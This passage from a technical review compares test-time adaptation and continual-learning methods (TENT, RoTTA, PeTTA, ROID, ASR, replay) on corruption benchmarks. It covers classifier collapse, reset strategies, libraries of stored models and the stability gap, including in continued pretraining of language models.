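It updated the variances in the same way. Without interference, the classifier stayed accurate. About 16% of the inputs it gave each label belonged to the other class, but these mistakes were symmetric and favored neither cluster.

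Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels to 0 at every step to imitate a difficult stream. On the first step, this raises the share of class-1 inputs among those labelled 0 from 16% to about 22%. The extra inputs raise class 0's stored mean and widen its variance. The dividing line moves toward class 1, so the classifier mislabels more class-1 inputs even without flipping, and these raise the mean further.

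By the end, the two clusters had merged. The stored distribution for class 0 approached the mean (1) and variance (2) of all the data together, and the classifier labelled everything 0. The update rule cannot undo this, because the stored values for class 1 change only when the classifier labels an input 1.

Hoang and colleagues define collapse for any number of classes. A classifier with true labels Y and predictions Ŷ has collapsed if there is a set of classes S for which

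Pr(Y ∈ S) > 0 but Pr(Ŷ ∈ S) → 0

In words, those classes still occur, but the network has stopped predicting them.

The condition for reaching that state uses three quantities. Let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, D the distance between the two true means, and d the distance from class 0's stored mean to class 1's true mean. The two-cluster model collapses if, for long enough,

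ε > 1 − d/D

with ε rising to its maximum, the overall share of class 1 in the data. (Hoang and colleagues call ε the false-negative rate, a name that usually means the share of class-1 inputs labelled 0.) The right-hand side is the fraction of the distance to class 1 that the stored mean has already covered. If the mean has moved from 0 to 0.5, it has gone a quarter of the way, and it will keep moving as long as more than 25% of the inputs labelled 0 are wrong.

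The stored mean for class 0 drifts because it moves toward the average of the inputs labelled 0. If the mislabelled inputs are typical of class 1, that average lies a fraction ε of the way from the true mean of class 0 to that of class 1. In practice, many mislabelled inputs fall just below the dividing line, closer to class 0 than typical class-1 inputs are, so the early drift should be slower than the formula suggests.

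The condition does not depend on the update rate, which was 0.05 in the simulation. The rate affects only how fast the mean moves, which fits Sójka and colleagues' finding that a slower teacher collapses later. The distance between classes also matters, because classes that are close together merge more easily. When RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C, it labelled nearly all animals "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles. The classes that merged tended to have similar features in the original network.

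### Twenty passes through the same corruptions

Hoang and colleagues then tested full-sized networks on 20 passes through the harshest corruptions. Images of the same class tended to appear together, so each batch contained mostly a few classes, although every class was equally common overall. The table gives the error rate on selected passes for five methods. TRIBE adds the original network to the teacher and student as a third model, and ROID repeatedly mixes the original weights into the adapted ones. PeTTA, the group's own method, restrains its updates more as the network's features drift further from their original values.

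| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, pass 1 | Pass 7 | Pass 20 | ImageNet-C, pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 8 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 46.2 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 99.9 |
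| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 60.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA started with little more than half the unadapted network's error but became worse than that network on the seventh pass. On ImageNet-C, its error fell for the first three passes, so the method would have seemed to be improving in a short test. The error then rose to 82.7% on the seventh pass and 95.1% on the eighth.

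PeTTA's error averaged 22.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 60.5% on ImageNet-C. TRIBE did better on CIFAR-10-C, averaging 17.5%, but it collapsed on ImageNet-C. It also showed signs of collapse on CIFAR-10-C in a longer test of 40 passes.

A method can have a high error without its errors building up over time. ROID's error on CIFAR-10-C was high but stable, which suggests a poor fit to class-correlated batches rather than accumulation. CoTTA had already failed by the end of its first pass, although its error was only 16.2% in Wang and colleagues' class-balanced stream. Normalizing with statistics from unbalanced batches probably explains much of that difference.

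Repetition does not seem to cause the collapse either. Hoang and colleagues also ran RoTTA on CCC, a long stream of corruptions that change gradually and do not cycle, and RoTTA's error reached about 100% within 40,200 batches. PeTTA's error averaged 64% on the same stream. Cycling through a fixed set of corruptions mainly keeps the difficulty constant over a long stream, so any rise in error must come from the network.

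The 20-pass test revisits only corruptions, so it gives no information about what happens when the fog clears for good.

### Error on clean images after adaptation

In their 2026 work on AcTTA, Kim and colleagues ran a network through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without restoring its weights and measured its error on clean images at each stage. With TENT, this error rose from 26.7% at the first corruption to 33.7% at the tenth and 48.4% at the last. With BN-adapt, which does not change the weights, it stayed between 27.4% and 28.0%.

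TENT and BN-adapt both normalize with the current batch's statistics, so the final gap of 20.9 points between them must come from TENT's weight changes. This aftereffect is roughly five times the 4.3 points implied by Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C test, in which the images nearly returned to clean. Kim and colleagues report no clean-image score for the unadapted network, so BN-adapt is the closest available baseline.

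TENT lost accuracy on A without gaining accuracy on B. On the last corruption, JPEG compression, its error was 57.3%, against 42.4% without adaptation. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2025 paper by the same group, similarly reports that once a network begins to lose accuracy on its source distribution, it becomes worse at adapting to new conditions.

CoTTA's clean-image error, by contrast, rose by about seven points to 34.3% at the first corruption, then stayed between 33.4% and 36.0%. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) reports progressively larger losses on the "initial domain" over 15 shifts for CoTTA, TENT and ROID. The results may not conflict, since "initial domain" could mean the first corruption rather than clean images.

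AcTTA adjusts the activation functions, the nonlinear operations between a network's layers. Its error averaged 26.3% on clean images, slightly lower than BN-adapt's, and 34.9% on corrupted images, compared with 40.9% for TENT. A network can therefore adapt to a series of corruptions without losing much accuracy on clean images, at least over a single pass.

These figures don't include a recovery time in A, because they measure the error at particular moments, not over time as a network continues adapting to clean images. TENT's loss has no term that pulls γ and β back toward their original values. Recovery would depend on the network still predicting most clean images correctly, and a network that has fully collapsed would have little chance of recovering.

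The size of the damage also depends heavily on the set-up. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT averages 34.2% error over one pass through CIFAR-100-C, while *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 60.9%, with the error rising from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. A difference in learning rate can produce such a gap. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a tenfold higher learning rate raised TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C from 35.3% to 51.6% at a batch size of 128.

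### Longer tests and newer networks

The longest tests do not support Maharana and colleagues' description of either CoTTA or RoTTA as remarkably stable over long periods. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many methods in a single code base. They used three difficulty levels of CCC and a stream that repeats four of the hardest ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. The figures below are accuracies, so higher is better.

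| Accuracy (%) | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Four corruptions, visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 18.8 | 37.2 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |

PeTTA again stayed more accurate than the unadapted network throughout, which supports the 2024 claim that it resists collapse. But it no longer looks like the best choice, because ROID was 13 points more accurate on the easy stream and 18 on the medium one. On Hoang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C stream, ROID's error had been three times PeTTA's. CoTTA's results are even less consistent. It was less accurate than the unadapted network on the two easier CCC streams, but its accuracy nearly doubled over 20 visits to the four corruptions. A method's success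 on one long stream is evidently a poor predictor of its success on another.

*One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the 20-pass design on CIFAR-100-C. Over those passes, RoTTA's error rises from 35.5% to 84.5%, while PeTTA's stays at about 35%. With a memory bank divided into several clusters, PeTTA's error falls from 33.8% to 32.5%, so the network benefits slightly from repeated exposure. The paper's average for plain PeTTA on CIFAR-10-C is 22.8%, identical to the original figure, so some of its baselines may be copied rather than rerun.

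Vision transformers start with higher accuracy, but they can collapse too. On the hard CCC stream, Lim and colleagues' unadapted transformer scored 14.8%, compared with 1.3% for the convolutional network in the table. ETA, a version of TENT that updates only on selected images, reduced the transformer's accuracy to 1.2%. Another method, CMF, raised the transformer's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.5% on the easy stream but reduced it to 1.8% on the hard one.

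Kim and colleagues' tests with small batches help to separate failures caused by noisy batch statistics from those caused by weight updates. Their transformer uses layer normalization, so noisy batch statistics cannot affect it. TENT improved the transformer when batches were large, but raised its error on ImageNet-C from 62.1% to 89.9% with batches of 4. The harm must therefore come from the weight updates, which are noisier and far more numerous when batches are small.

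Training on large collections of images and text does not prevent collapse either. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models and counted a run as collapsed when more than half of the predictions went to one class. Six of the models collapsed under TENT on at least some corruptions, assigning between 61% and 96% of images to a single class, depending on the model. The seventh, MetaCLIP, differs from CLIP mainly in how its makers selected the training data. It did not collapse, and TENT raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.9% to 84.5%.

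All seven models are roughly the size of the standard "base" transformer, so these results don't show whether much larger models would behave differently. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes under B would start with fewer wrong pseudo-labels, which should at least delay the feedback loop. But starting with fewer errors did not keep the transformer from collapsing on the hard CCC stream, and in the two-cluster model even a classifier that started with the correct parameters collapsed once its errors became lopsided.

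## Going back to an earlier state: resets, anchors and stored models

There are three main ways to return an adapted network to a state that worked. A reset replaces some or all of the adapted weights with saved earlier ones, usually those from the original training. An anchor keeps the adapted weights but adds a penalty that grows with their distance from the original network. A library saves a state for each condition the network has met and restores the matching one when that condition returns. Resets and anchors usually move the network back toward a state suited to the source distribution, while a library can also restore one suited to a later condition, such as fog.

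### Full resets at fixed intervals

Press and colleagues (2023) proposed RDumb, which adapts with ETA and restores all the original weights every 1,000 batches, regardless of the inputs. When Lim and colleagues reran it on the three CCC streams, the resets raised ETA's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.5% on the easy stream, from 19.0% to 39.4% on the medium one and from 0.3% to 9.8% on the hard one. The unadapted network scored 1.3% on the hard stream, so ETA beat it only with resets.

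Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard stream. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by an average of 4.3. The net immediate effect was a loss of about two points, so the benefit of resetting must come later, from preventing collapse. The 11.6-point average loss was larger than RDumb's overall accuracy, so the harmful resets happened when the network was doing unusually well.

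After a harmful reset, the network took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best performance. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the stream. But if only 40% of resets require a recovery, the share is closer to 9%.

In an A-B-A stream, resetting the weights on a fixed schedule limits how long an aftereffect can last, because the next reset undoes any changes to the weights. If A returns at a random moment, that reset comes 500 batches later on average.

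RDumb's accuracy depends heavily on the interval between resets. Hoang and colleagues reset it every 1,000 images, or about 16 batches of 64. On their 20-pass tests, its error averaged 31.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 72.8% on ImageNet-C, compared with 22.8% and 60.5% for PeTTA. With 1,000 batches between resets, RDumb was about 13 points more accurate than PeTTA on Lim and colleagues' easy stream. The streams differ, but Hoang and colleagues' comparison probably understated how accurate RDumb can be.

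### Resets triggered by a change

Niloy and colleagues reset the network when the inputs appear to change:

1. A frozen copy of the original network processes each new batch, and the method takes the batch's mean and variance in the normalization layers of the copy's last block.
2. It measures how far these are from their running averages, using the KL divergence.
3. If the divergence exceeds its own recent average by more than a set number of standard deviations, the method treats this as a change of conditions.
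4. It then restores the original weights, predicts on the batch and resumes adapting.

Because the copy never adapts, errors in the adapted network cannot distort the detector. The method also resets before it predicts, so if A is the source distribution and the method detects the return, the network uses its original weights even on the first batch of A. The gain could be large. In Wang and colleagues' test, resetting at every change avoided TENT's 4.3-point aftereffect, although the experimenters supplied the times of the changes. The published algorithm restores only the weights, so Adam's averages from B would carry over unless the user cleared them.

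A slow change may never produce a clear enough peak in the divergence to trigger a reset. A network can also collapse during a long, unchanging B, when there is no shift to trigger one.

### Choosing when to reset and how much

Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR, looks for signs of collapse in the predictions. It averages the network's class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities pₖ, and computes

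C = Σ pₖ log pₖ

C is the entropy with its sign reversed. With ten classes, it is −2.3 when the probabilities are equal and 0 when one class has all of them. ASR resets when C rises above its running average. It then restarts that average at a high value to prevent another reset until the average has settled.

A larger excess leads to a larger reset. ASR restores a share of the layers equal to

r = r₀ + λ(C − C_average)

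counting back from the output, because earlier studies found that damage from wrong labels starts there. In a network with 15 layers, r = 0.5 restores the last eight. To recover some of what a reset erases, ASR also pulls the weights toward an average of their past adapted values. The pull is stronger on weights that matter more to the predictions.

The table shows the effect of adding RDumb's resets or ASR to ROID, which already mixes the original weights into the adapted ones.

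| Accuracy (%) | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Four corruptions, visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

Both the timing and the extent of the resets contributed to ASR's accuracy. On one version of CCC, its accuracy averaged 38.3% over the three difficulty levels. This fell to 35.9% with resets on a fixed schedule and to 35.4% when every reset covered all layers. Removing the pull toward past weights lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

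ASR was hardly better than RDumb at avoiding harmful resets, which made up 38% of ASR's total. But its harmful resets did much less damage, lowering accuracy by 2.5 points and taking 32 batches to recover from. Accuracy even rose when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that ASR made more unnecessary resets, perhaps because these interrupted updates from unbalanced batches.

Resetting late did more harm. When ASR reset only after C exceeded its average by 0.01, ETA's accuracy stayed at about 28% through all 20 visits to the four corruptions, instead of rising to 39.1%. By then, the weights ASR was saving for later use were already damaged.

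### An anchor that tightens as the network drifts

PeTTA tries to prevent the damage in the first place. Before deployment, it records the mean μ₀ and variance σ² of the network's internal features for each class, using a small sample from the source distribution. During deployment, it keeps a running mean μ of the features of images that it assigns to that class. The drift for the class is

γ = 1 − exp(−Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

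where i runs over the features. Drift is 0 when the means match and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages γ over the classes it predicted in the current batch and uses the result to set two quantities:

penalty on distance from the original weights = γ · λ₀

update rate of the teacher = (1 − γ) · α₀

On the corruption benchmarks, λ₀ is 10 and α₀ is 0.001. If one feature's mean is half a standard deviation off, γ is 0.22, so the penalty is 2.2 and the update rate is 0.00078. If it is two standard deviations off, γ is 0.98, and the update rate falls to about 0.00002. Small differences add up, so 100 features that are each off by a fifth of a standard deviation have the same effect as one that is off by two.

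PeTTA has a second anchor, of constant strength, which penalizes the student when its predictions differ from the original network's. This anchor mattered most on ImageNet-C, where the error over 20 passes averaged 93.4% without either anchor. A fixed penalty on the weights reduced the error only to 92.9%, while the prediction anchor by itself reduced it to 68.1%. The full method reduced it to 60.5%.

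Slowing the teacher keeps it near the original weights, but also means it can hardly return to them once it has drifted. PeTTA is therefore better suited to preventing collapse than to repairing it, and Hoang and colleagues themselves regard a full reset as the only remedy for a network that has already collapsed.

The drift measure also cannot distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the images. Dense fog alters the features even if the weights stay the same, so it can slow adaptation just when adaptation is needed. This may be one reason PeTTA was less accurate than ROID in Lim and colleagues' tests.

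Full resets had little left to correct where the anchor had already prevented collapse. On the three CCC streams, adding RDumb to PeTTA lowered its accuracy by up to 0.25 points, while adding ASR raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

### Whether resets erase useful learning

A reset also discards whatever the network learned correctly. *SloMo-Fast* argues that ASR's resets are "actively harmful" when conditions recur, because the network could have reused what it learned earlier. The paper proposes a network with two teachers. One follows the student closely, and the other changes slowly. The slower teacher is guided by typical features of each class, which the method collects from confident predictions.

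The paper's cyclic test groups corruptions into noise, blur, weather, digital changes and distortion, then cycles through the groups repeatedly in the same order. The paper describes no phase with clean images, so the test covers only the return to an earlier shifted condition. ReservoirTTA, listed in the table, is a library method that keeps several specialized models.

| Error in the cyclic test (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
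|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 17.0 | 34.7 | 59.7 |
| ROID | 16.3 | 29.4 | 54.6 |
| ASR | 19.4 | 40.5 | 56.4 |
| PeTTA | 18.2 | 38.6 | 55.2 |
| ReservoirTTA | 14.6 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| SloMo-Fast | 12.4 | 26.9 | 51.9 |

ASR's poor results fit the argument, but they do not show that resets are the cause, because these methods differ in many other ways. ASR's results depend heavily on the method it is added to. On CCC, it averaged 38.8% accuracy with ROID but only 23.4% with PeTTA. The size of SloMo-Fast's lead is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the method's best cyclic error on CIFAR-10-C as 14.6%, which would only tie with ReservoirTTA.

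Lim and colleagues' 20-visit test is better evidence because it compares different resets on the same method. Over the 20 visits, ROID improved by 2.7 points without resets but by only 0.2 points with RDumb, so the argument holds for full resets on a fixed schedule. With ASR, which resets only part of the network, ROID improved by 7.3 points, so a network can still benefit from repeated exposure when it is partly reset.

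SloMo-Fast itself restores some randomly chosen weights to their original values, as CoTTA does. Without this step, its error on a non-repeating ImageNet-C stream rose from 52.8% to 55.4%. The disagreement is therefore about how much to restore and when.

### A day-night-day stream

Suppose a camera's network is trained on daylight pictures, and its input then changes abruptly from day to night and back to day. A reset at dawn restores weights that suit the day exactly. Forgetting the night does no harm during the day, but the network has to learn the night again at the next dusk.

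The invented run from the first section can show how large that cost might be. Error at nightfall starts at 30% and falls to 15%, which takes 200 batches from the original weights or 50 if the network kept its earlier learning. If the error falls in a straight line, the extra error adds up to 15 × 200 / 2 = 1,500 point-batches with a reset and 375 without. Keeping the adapted weights also adds 280 point-batches at dawn, from an aftereffect that starts at 7 points and fades over 80 batches. In total, the network that never resets accumulates 845 fewer point-batches of error per cycle. If day and night last 1,000 batches each, its average error is about 0.4 points lower.

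This advantage is easy to lose if errors build up. RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose by an average of 2.4 points per pass over 20 passes. At a similar rate, a network that never resets would soon do worse than one that resets every dawn.

Resetting is less attractive if the network originally learned from, say, computer-generated streets. Day is then a shifted condition too, so resetting at every change means relearning both day and night. Saving a set of weights for each condition would avoid the relearning without carrying errors from one to the other.

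### Libraries of saved models

Zhan and colleagues built such a library for forecasting, called the Continuous Evolution Pool. Each saved forecaster has an address made of two numbers, the mean and the spread of the values it has handled. For each new input window, the system does the following:

1. It computes the window's mean and standard deviation and finds the forecaster with the nearest address.
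2. If the window's mean is within three stored standard deviations of that forecaster's mean, the system uses the forecaster and later updates it.
3. If the mean is further away, the system copies the forecaster, gives the copy the new address and trains the copy instead.

The system updates only the chosen forecaster, so the others stay unchanged until their conditions return. It also skips an update if the values it was predicting turn out to belong to a new condition.

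When the input reverts, the system may switch back late or create an unnecessary forecaster. In the first section's example, where demand is 100 in A and 130 in B, the mean of the seven-day window falls to 125.7 one day after the return to A, then to 121.4, 117.1 and 112.9. If both stored standard deviations are 5 and the system checks the window every day, it switches back to A's forecaster after four days, when the mean reaches 112.9. If both are 3, the mean of 117.1 on the third day is too far from either address, and the system creates a forecaster for a condition that does not exist.

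The system removes such mistakes by deleting any forecaster that has been idle for more than 1.5 times as long as it has been in use. This rule can also delete useful forecasters. A winter forecaster that has been used for three months is deleted after four and a half months of disuse, well before the next winter. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the system could save forecasters to disk instead of deleting them.

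The library reduced squared error in 47 of the 56 combinations of seven forecaster types and eight datasets, by 3.5% on average. The largest reduction was 23.9%, on exchange rates. The library made no difference on road traffic, because the system never detected a distinct new condition.

Libraries of saved models have a more mixed record in label-free image classification, where the saved models can collapse too. In Lim and colleagues' reruns, adding ReservoirTTA to ETA raised accuracy from 19.0% to 42.0% on the medium CCC stream, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the hard stream, where ASR reached 17.1%.

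### What remembering can save

A result from online learning shows how much a library of stored models could help in the ideal case. A learner follows the advice of many fixed forecasters, called experts, and the best one changes from time to time. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) gave an algorithm that weights each expert and lowers the weight when that expert predicts badly. At every step, it also redistributes a small share of the total weight among the experts, so that one with a low weight can regain it quickly.

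Under log loss, the learner's extra loss over always following the right expert is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the sequence of experts. Naming one of 1,000 experts takes log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits. If the learner treats every switch as new, describing 100 switches takes about 1,000 bits.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) changed the algorithm so that it returns some weight to experts that did well in the past. If only two experts are ever in use, naming them takes 20 bits and each switch takes one more bit to identify the next expert, for a total of about 120 bits. The bit per switch is redundant with exactly two experts, since a switch can only lead to the other one. Both totals exclude the bits needed to describe when the switches happen.

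### What a false match costs

Experts in this theory are fixed in advance, whereas a network has to learn each condition from data that it may file in the wrong place. Zhan and colleagues give a rough upper bound on the extra loss of their library over T steps:

εTL + c√(KT) + KWL

Here ε is the chance of choosing the wrong forecaster at a given step, L is the largest possible loss per step, K is the number of conditions, W is the warm-up time for each condition and c is a constant. The middle term is the loss from learning the conditions. For 100,000 steps, two conditions and L = c = 1, this term is about 450, while a 1% rate of false matches adds 1,000. Zhan and colleagues treat false matches as negligible because they assume the addresses are far apart.

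*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a learner that tracks the mean of a noisy signal as it switches S times among M values. If the learner starts again after each switch, its error after n observations is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Its total error over a stream of T observations is then on the order of σ√(ST). Correctly pooling all the data from earlier visits to the same value reduces the total to about σ√(MT). For 100 switches between two values, this is about a sevenfold reduction. However, matching new data to the wrong earlier value can spoil the stored data.

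However, detecting a switch takes time, and the observations that arrive in the meantime go into the wrong record. Suppose the record for A holds 1,000 observations, 50 of which came from B, and the two means are σ apart. The record's mean is then off by 0.05σ. When A returns, pooling the record with new observations helps at first, but after about 670 new observations the learner would do better to use only the new ones.

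Gafni and colleagues' algorithm reuses only blocks of past data whose means are statistically compatible with the current data, and it limits each block's influence on later predictions. More reuse draws on more good data but also repeats more old errors, so total error is lowest at an intermediate amount of reuse.

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid some loss in performance from having to detect switches, and that this loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of switches. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner can match perfect pooling only if there are at most about √T switches, where T is the number of observations. In a stream of a million observations, that allows roughly 1,000 switches, with visits lasting about 1,000 observations on average.

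## Retraining on the new data: forgetting, temporary drops and faster relearning

Training with correct labels avoids the main danger of label-free adaptation, which is that the network trains on its own mistakes. But labels for B do not protect what the network learned from A. If engineers train a network with labels on A, then on B, then on A again, its error on A can change in four ways that people often confuse.

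| Effect | When it appears | What happens to the error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | During B | It rises a lot and stays high |
| Stability gap | Just after B begins | It jumps, then falls again while B continues |
| Anticipatory recovery | Late in B, if the same sequence has repeated several times | It falls before A returns |
| Savings | After A returns | It falls faster than when the network first learned A |

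A single test at the end of B can detect only catastrophic forgetting. The other effects require measurements during B or after the return to A. One run can also show several of these effects. For example, a network's error may suggest that it has forgotten A completely, but the network may then relearn A unusually fast.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

During B, each training step follows the gradient of B's loss alone, which does not penalize a rise in the error on A. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap, the use of the same internal units to represent old and new material. Giving each condition its own units would prevent this forgetting, but it would also prevent the network from using what it learned in one condition to help with another.

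Forgetting is avoidable in principle under covariate shift, but under concept shift only if something in the input shows which condition holds.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay. Engineers keep some labelled examples of A and mix them into the batches during B, so the network minimizes a combined loss, L_A + L_B. If they keep all the old data, replay becomes joint training on everything seen so far.

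### The discovery of the stability gap

Researchers used to test continual learning methods only after the network had finished training on each new dataset. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested after every update instead. They found that accuracy on old data fell sharply as soon as training on new data began, then partly or fully recovered. They named this drop and recovery the stability gap.

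De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 classes of photographs, in 20 groups of five. At the end, its accuracy averaged 32.9% across all the groups, but the lowest accuracy that each earlier group reached during training averaged 0.5%. When they tested only once every 1,000 updates, the second figure was 3.6%, because infrequent tests missed the lowest points. Much of the loss was permanent, so the 0.5% reflects lasting forgetting as well as temporary drops.

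Their experiment with rotated handwritten digits separates the two better. It is also a clean case of covariate shift, because rotating a digit changes the image but not its label. The network learned three versions of the same digits, each rotated a fixed angle further than the last. Increasing that angle from 10° to 80° lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, but it lowered the minimum accuracy on earlier versions by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. The larger shift therefore worsened the temporary drop much more than it reduced final accuracy.

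### Why the drop occurs and then reverses

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into two parts:

∇L = α∇L_new + (1 − α)∇L_old

where α sets the balance between new and old data. At the end of training on A, the network is near a minimum of A's loss, so ∇L_old is close to zero. When B begins, ∇L_new is large and determines almost the whole step. The weights move away from A's solution, the error on the replayed examples rises, and ∇L_old grows with it. Eventually it is large enough to pull the weights back toward values that suit A. So replay preserves old knowledge partly by letting the network lose it and learn it again.

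An invented example with two weights, x and y, shows the whole sequence. The old task's loss is ½(x − y)², which is zero whenever the weights are equal. The new task's loss is 2(x − 1)², which is zero when x is 1. Both weights start at 0, and the network trains on the sum of the losses with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | x | y | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
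| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

On the first step, the old loss has no gradient, so only x moves. The old loss peaks at step 3 and then fades as y catches up with x. The combined loss, which is all that gradient descent minimizes, falls at every step. Raising x and y together would have avoided the peak, since the old loss is zero wherever they are equal.

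The same reasoning applies to methods that protect old knowledge by penalizing changes to the weights or to the network's predictions, because the penalty has no gradient until those changes occur. De Lange and colleagues found gaps with both kinds of penalty, and also with GEM, which alters any step that would raise the loss on stored examples. On handwritten digits, GEM's gap was larger than that of plain replay. The explanation fits GEM less well, because its corrections were often large when a new task began.

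### Replaying all the old data does not remove it

Storing more examples does not remove the gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on five versions of a CIFAR image dataset in turn, each time including all the data from earlier versions. Accuracy on the first version still dropped severely at each change. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, report that the gap also persists under joint training with Adam and with momentum, although both optimizers combine fast and slow averages.

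Hess and colleagues argue that the training objective is sound and the problem is the path the weights take. They point to earlier work in which a straight line through weight space connected the old solution to the joint one, and loss on the old task stayed low along the whole line. The two-weight example has such a line, but finding one in a real network is harder. In preregistered experiments, Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM-style corrections to each step and saw no clear or consistent benefit.

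### How much of the gap lies in the last layer

An image classifier has a body, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a final linear layer, or head, which turns the features into class scores. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) compared the head with a simpler classifier that averages the features of known examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Both used the same body at every stage of training, so any difference in their results had to come from how they classified the features.

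The table shows the largest drop in accuracy on old classes while the network learned new ones, as a percentage of the accuracy beforehand. The averages in the third column use all the old training data, while those in the fourth use only the 2,000 stored examples that were also available for replay.

| Dataset and number of class groups | Linear head | Nearest average, all data | Nearest average, stored examples |
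|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 groups | 54.0 | 13.9 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 groups | 63.0 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 groups | 61.6 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

The third column unfairly favors the simpler classifier, but even in the fourth, its drops are at most half as large as the linear head's. Most of the gap in these tests therefore came from the head, while the features stayed usable. Łapacz and colleagues tested only once per pass through the data, so they may have missed brief drops with either classifier. Each group also added new classes, which forces the head to change. The head might account for less of the gap when fog arrives and the classes stay the same.

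### Language models and reinforcement learning

Developers often continue training a finished language model on text from one field. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Meanwhile, its ability to predict medical text improved steadily. A smaller model, TinyLlama, showed the same pattern.

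Guo and colleagues argue that answering a medical question takes both medical knowledge and a general ability to follow instructions, and that early training damages this general ability before medical knowledge has improved enough to compensate. Scores on common-sense questions also fell and then recovered, which supports this explanation. But the model was not replaying old data, so the gradient that restored the general ability must have come from the medical text. This makes the link to De Lange and colleagues' account loose. Guo and colleagues also observed that the top layers changed less than the bottom ones at first, which they interpret as a lack of protection for older skills. It could equally mean that the new data required little change in the top layers.

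Training repeatedly on a small, high-quality subset of the medical text, and mixing in general text in roughly its original proportions, shortened the drop. OpenLlama's average medical score rose from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. Better data would probably have raised the score anyway, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from shortening the drop.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its training data depend on its own actions. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the stability gap in four algorithms: DQN, DDPG and two versions of SAC. Their agents learned to balance a pole using four numbers that describe its state. To create a new task, the researchers multiplied these numbers by a fixed random matrix that preserves distances and angles. The physics, actions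 and rewards stayed the same, and the input also included a task label. One network could therefore learn all three tasks, and every algorithm did so when trained on them together.

The experimenters then introduced the tasks one at a time, while the agent kept full access to the earlier ones and trained on equal amounts of each. They measured performance on every task every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after a change, and repeated each experiment 50 times. With all four algorithms, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one change, then partly or fully recovered.

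Three controls rule out simple causes of the drop. In the main experiment, Pusch and colleagues cleared the Adam optimizer's averages and the stored experience at each change. The drop also appeared when they kept both, so neither stale averages nor the reset can be the whole explanation. Restarting the agent's exploration settings at each change made no difference to the pattern. The pattern also remained when they used an average that ignores the best and worst runs, so a few failed runs did not create it.

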